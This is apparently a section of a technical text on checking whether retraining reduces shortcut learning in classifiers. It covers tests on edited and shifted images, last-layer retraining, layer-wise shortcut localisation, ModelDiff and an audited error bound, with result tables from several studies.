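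Generated edits failed on the celebrity photographs, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Gender has no separate region that an editor could repaint without changing the hair. In the first run, the audit dropped the edits based on "a man" because it judged that 11 of the 33 had changed the hair colour or the person. The remaining edits were based on a beard and a sports stadium. Retraining the last layer on them gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. Alavi suspects that adding and removing beards damaged the part of the picture that also shows the hair. In the other two runs, no edit survived the audit, so the procedure returned the ordinary network unchanged.

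## Checking whether the network now uses more features

When retraining does change a network, test accuracy is a poor guide to which features it has gained. In Alavi's test with cats, dogs and four shortcuts, randomising all four shortcuts lowered accuracy by 26 points on images like those in training. Alavi then replaced each cat with a dog and each dog with a cat, leaving the shortcuts that matched the original label. The ordinary network never classified the new animal correctly, but the retrained network did so 71.2% of the time, which shows that it had learned to recognise the animals even though its accuracy had fallen.

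In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) found that random flips and crops raised accuracy from 81% to 89% on one set of animal photographs, but also made networks rely more on the webs around spiders.

A network can also learn other features without using more features in total. Reversing one of the four shortcuts changed the ordinary network's score by 3.6 to 7.5 on average, and the retrained network's by less than 0.2. The retrained network relied on the animal instead of the shortcuts. That is usually the goal for a cow classifier, but someone who wants several features to back each other up would have to check that the network still uses the old ones.

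### Transformations that training did not include

The obvious check is to repeat the suppression tests on both networks. The transformations should differ from those used in training, because a network trained on images cut into shuffled squares may only have learned to ignore the seams between them.

Alavi's experiment with text shows that a familiar test can be misleading. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the number of words the two sentences share. Alavi trained networks on sentences that a language model had rewritten in up to 12 ways, such as making them longer or adding a negation. One test measured how often the same 12 kinds of rewriting changed a network's answer. The other used HANS, a separate collection in which shared words point to the wrong answer half the time.

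| Training | Answers changed by rewriting (%) | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 | 59.0 |
| All 12 kinds, 4,000 steps | 8.8 | 59.4 |
| All 12 kinds, 12,000 steps | 8.6 | 63.3 |
| Kinds suggested by the network's mistakes, 12,000 steps | 10.6 | 62.9 |

After 4,000 steps, the rewriting affected the networks less, but they did no better on HANS. The networks in the last row did better on HANS, but the rewriting affected them almost as much as before. The first test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

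Someone who trained a network on photographs with swapped backgrounds could test it on photographs cropped to the animal, or collect photographs of empty meadows to test it on, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders.

### Reporting every flip group

If the shortcuts are known, a table of accuracy in every flip group shows changes that don't appear in summary figures. In Alavi's 16 combinations of removed shortcuts, average accuracy over the flip groups stayed between 50% and 56% as long as at least one shortcut remained, and worst-group accuracy was below 3% in all but one case. But removing one more shortcut raised accuracy by 28.1 points on average in groups where that shortcut had been misleading, which largely offset the losses in groups where it had been helping.

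When worst-group accuracy is stuck near zero, the group's average margin can still show partial progress. This margin rose in all 32 comparisons in which Alavi removed one more shortcut.

Alavi could draw the shortcuts onto all 2,000 test images for every group. With ordinary photographs the groups are much smaller, and each further shortcut doubles their number. Alavi's version of UrbanCars has 125 test images for each combination of car, background and second object. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for such a group is

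$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{125}}\approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points, so a change of a few points in one group may be chance.

### Testing on shifted data

Another check is to use test images in which the shortcut's link to the label has changed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used this check to compare ways of dealing with a known shortcut. In one task, networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, they were trained to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the shortcut was a filter that removed a narrow band of frequencies. The shortcut matched the correct label in 95% of the training images, but matched the wrong label in 95% of the images in the reversed test set.

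All the methods leave the images unchanged. Rebalancing shows the network rare combinations of label and shortcut more often. Adversarial training penalises features from which a second classifier can predict the shortcut. The last two methods in the table split the network's features into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalise statistical dependence between the parts, measured by distance correlation or mutual information.

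The table gives the AUC in percent, with chance level at 50 in every column. The "shortcut readable" columns show how accurately a simple classifier could read the shortcut from the features used for the diagnosis.

| Training | X-rays, usual test | X-rays, reversed | Shortcut readable | Eye scans, usual test | Eye scans, reversed | Shortcut readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 46 | 85 | 99 | 74 | 84 |
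| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67 | 99 | 90 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 69 | 99 | 93 | 76 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54 | 99 | 98 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52 | 98 | 97 | 53 |

All the methods scored equally well on the usual eye scans, which had no filter applied, but their scores differed by up to 24 points on the reversed set. For the X-rays, the ordinary network scored 79 on both the usual test set and one in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated, so its reliance on sex showed only on the reversed set.

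A method may also appear useless because the networks barely relied on the shortcut to begin with. In a third task, which used handwritten digits with stroke thickness as the shortcut, no method helped much until the shortcut matched the label more than 85% of the time. When it matched 98% of the time, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points.

Müller and Berens had used distance correlation on retinal images in earlier work, so they were not entirely neutral. On the X-rays, plain rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods. Every method needs the value of the shortcut for each training image, and each task had only one known shortcut.

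Two studies suggest that a single measurement, such as shape bias, cannot replace all these tests. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. It tested whether the networks' shape bias and their preferences for particular frequencies predicted performance on several kinds of altered and unfamiliar images. None of these preferences predicted performance on every kind. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that the network with the strongest shape bias was not the most robust.

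### A control with irrelevant edits

Editing images also makes the training images more varied and often lengthens training, and either may improve a network even if it learns no new features. A control network should therefore train for as long and on as many edited images, but with edits that leave the suspected shortcut in place. The placebo edits described in the previous section would work well.

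In Alavi's test with birds and a watermark, worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 76.3% with edits picked at random from the library, and 98.2% with the selected edits, so selection clearly mattered. But the library contained the background and watermark edits as well as mirroring, crops and colour changes, so the ten-point gain from random edits does not measure the effect of irrelevant edits alone.

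The text experiment shows why networks should be compared at the same training length. Training for 12,000 steps instead of 4,000 on the same 12 kinds of rewriting raised accuracy on HANS by 3.9 points, about as much as the selected kinds gained over ordinary training. At equal training length, selecting the kinds gave no advantage.

### Features the network lacks and features it ignores

If the tests show that a network still does not use the core feature, the remedy depends on whether the network represents that feature. A network may have activations that respond to the shape of a cow but give them almost no weight in its last layer. Or it may have no activations that respond to shape, in which case changing the last layer's weights will not help.

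Last-layer retraining distinguishes the two cases. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) use deep feature reweighting, described in the previous section. They freeze all the other layers and fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This matched or beat much more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. The networks had therefore learned the core features in ordinary training, although their original last layers relied on the shortcut. When Alavi ran the method, he used logistic regression for the new layer, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and averaged over 20 random subsets with equal numbers of images from each group.

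Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used the same procedure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to compare the features that networks learn. They found that the features from ordinary training were about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. The network's design and pretraining made more difference. Alavi's results with six pretrained networks are consistent with this. On the birds with a watermark, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 54.7% for a ResNet-18 to 85.4% for a large CLIP model.

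These findings do not hold for every network. Retraining the last layer on edited images nearly fixed Alavi's pretrained bird network, which reached 95.7% accuracy on its worst group. The cat and dog network, trained from random weights, reached only 19.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points over five runs. Deep feature reweighting reached 43.6% on the same frozen features, which is worse than guessing. Alavi concludes that the bird network had the core feature but did not use it, while the other network had never represented it.

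The comparison suggests that pretraining matters, but the photographs, the size of the network and the number of shortcuts also differed. Training the same architecture on the same dataset with and without pretraining would isolate its effect.

Before claiming that edits taught a network new features, researchers should retrain the last layer of the old network to see how much of the gain comes from features it already had. On the bird images, those features accounted for most of the gain.

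A shortcut can also stay readable from a network's features after the network has largely stopped relying on it. In Müller and Berens's digit task, rebalancing raised the AUC on the reversed test set from 88 to 97. Yet a classifier could still read stroke thickness, the shortcut, from the features with 84% accuracy, compared with 80% after ordinary training.

### Measuring the shortcut layer by layer

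Last-layer retraining treats everything below the last layer as one piece. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided networks into six blocks to find out how much each contributes. They made two versions of each training set. In the clean version the shortcut did not predict the label, and in the skewed version it matched the label in almost every image. Besides training a network on each version, they trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones. They trained all the blocks of a hybrid at the same time so that the blocks could adapt to one another.

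Let e be a network's error on clean test images. The share of the damage that a clean last layer can undo is

$$\frac{e_{\text{skewed}}-e_{\text{skewed features, clean last layer}}}{e_{\text{skewed}}-e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For four network designs fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and tested on three datasets, the last layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of the error added by skewed training. On Waterbirds, for example, a ResNet-18 had 2.1% error after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The last layer accounted for 67% of that increase, so training it alone on clean images would lower the error to about 7.4%. This agrees with the success of last-layer retraining on pretrained networks, but also shows that some of the added error comes from earlier layers.

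The reverse hybrid had clean features and a last layer trained on skewed images. On Waterbirds and on CIFAR-10 images watermarked with a small digit, its error was almost the same as the fully clean network's. The last layer therefore learns these shortcuts mainly when the layers below have already made them easy to read. On the celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, the skewed last layer caused up to 17.5% of the damage by itself.

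No single block accounted for a whole shortcut. The blocks that made the watermark readable tended to come earlier than those that made gender readable, and the pattern also depended on the network's design. Tsoy and Konstantinov then changed the learning rate of one or two blocks at a time. A statistical model based largely on their measurements explained 36% to 54% of the variation in how well this worked, but only 5% to 7% when they changed the weight decay instead. They conclude that layer-specific remedies have to suit the dataset and the network.

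Measuring the shares requires a clean version of the training set, which people with a real shortcut problem usually don't have. The figures also come from pretrained networks, so they do not conflict with the fact that Alavi failed to repair the cat and dog network through its last layer.

### Comparing two procedures through their training images

Most of these checks start from a feature that someone has named. ModelDiff, the method of Shah, Park and colleagues, looks for differences between two training procedures without such a list. It relies on the idea that networks using different features will depend on different training images. To find features that procedure A uses and procedure B does not:

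1. Train many networks with each procedure, each on a random subset of the training images.
2. For each test image x, fit a formula that predicts the networks' output from the subset S′ they trained on,

$$f(x,S')\approx\theta_x\cdot\mathbf 1_{S'},$$

where the vector 1 has an entry of 1 for every training image in the subset and 0 for the rest. Each entry of θ then shows how much the prediction for x depends on one training image.

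3. Scale each θ to length 1 and subtract from A's version the part that points in the same direction as B's.
4. Use principal component analysis to find combinations of training images that keep recurring in what is left.
5. Look at the test images that match each combination best, guess what they have in common, and add that feature to other images to see whether it affects A's networks more than B's.

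Suppose the test image is a spider on a web, and only two training images matter, one of a spider in the same pose and one with a similar web. If B's vector is (1, 0) and A's is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the part of A's vector that it shares with B's leaves (0, 0.8), which corresponds to the web.

The researchers used this method to find the effect of flips and crops. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Living17, a set of animal photographs taken from ImageNet, with and without the two augmentations. One recurring combination led them to spiders on webs and another to salamanders with yellow polka dots. Adding a web to random images raised the probability of "spider" by 15% on average for networks trained with augmentation, and by 1% for networks trained without it. The researchers report that augmentation also made the networks more likely to rely on textures such as the dots. One plausible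 reason for the reliance on webs is that a random crop sometimes removes the spider and leaves only its web, while the image keeps the label "spider".

Shah, Park and colleagues also compared networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining weakened one shortcut and strengthened another. A yellow patch raised the probability of "landbird" by 12% for the networks that started from random weights and lowered it by 4% for the pretrained ones. A human face in the background lowered that probability by 1% for the networks that started from random weights and raised it by 4% for the pretrained ones.

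To compare ordinary training with training on edited images, a practitioner would treat the editing as part of the training procedure, so that both procedures start from the same photographs. Training so many networks takes a lot of compute, and step 5 still depends on a person noticing what the images have in common.

### An error bound with an audit

The last check in Alavi's procedure is an upper limit on the network's error on edited images. If an edit leaves the true label unchanged, the network can be wrong about the edited image only if it was wrong about the original or the edit changed its answer. The error on edited images is therefore at most the original error plus the share of such edits that change the answer.

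That share is not directly observable, because some accepted edits are bad. If a share δ of the accepted edits is bad, the rate of changed answers among the valid ones is at most the rate among all accepted edits divided by 1 − δ. With allowances for chance, the bound is

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\hat e+\varepsilon_1+\max_t\frac{\hat c_t+\varepsilon_2}{1-\bar\delta_t}.$$

Here ê is the error on held-out images, ĉ_t is the share of accepted edits of type t that change the answer, and δ̄_t is an upper limit from an audit on the share of bad edits. The allowances shrink with the square root of the number of images. The bound holds with 95% probability for any mixture of original images and images with a single valid edit.

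With 1,000 held-out images, 1,000 edits of each of four types, and an audit of 50 edits per type that finds none bad, ε₁ is 0.045, ε₂ is 0.052 and δ̄ is 0.104. If the network is wrong on 28% of the originals and 2% of the edits change its answer, the bound is

$$0.28+0.045+\frac{0.02+0.052}{0.896}\approx0.41.$$

For the cats and dogs, Alavi's bounds averaged 40%, compared with a measured error of 27%. For the birds, they were between 7.8% and 8.9%, compared with measured errors of 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound held in every case but was loose, mostly because of the small samples.

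It also requires new images and a new audit, since reusing those that helped to choose the edits would bias the result. The auditor must make no mistakes. Alavi could guarantee this for images assembled from layers, but not for the generated edits, which a second model audited.

The validator also must not favour some images over others. In a simulation, the bound failed in 98% of runs when the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the network's answer, but in none when it rejected half of them. A validator that relies on the same shortcut as the network could easily reject edits in this way.

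The bound does not cover several edits at once. In another of Alavi's simulations, adding the terms for two shortcuts suggested an error of at most 52%, but the classifier was wrong every time both shortcuts were reversed.

The bound also doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits change. After Alavi removed four of the eight shortcuts from the cat and dog images, the network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and almost never erred when only the four removed shortcuts were misleading. Its bound would be about 11% with the sample sizes above if the edits never changed its answer. But its accuracy was zero on images where the other four shortcuts all pointed to the wrong label.
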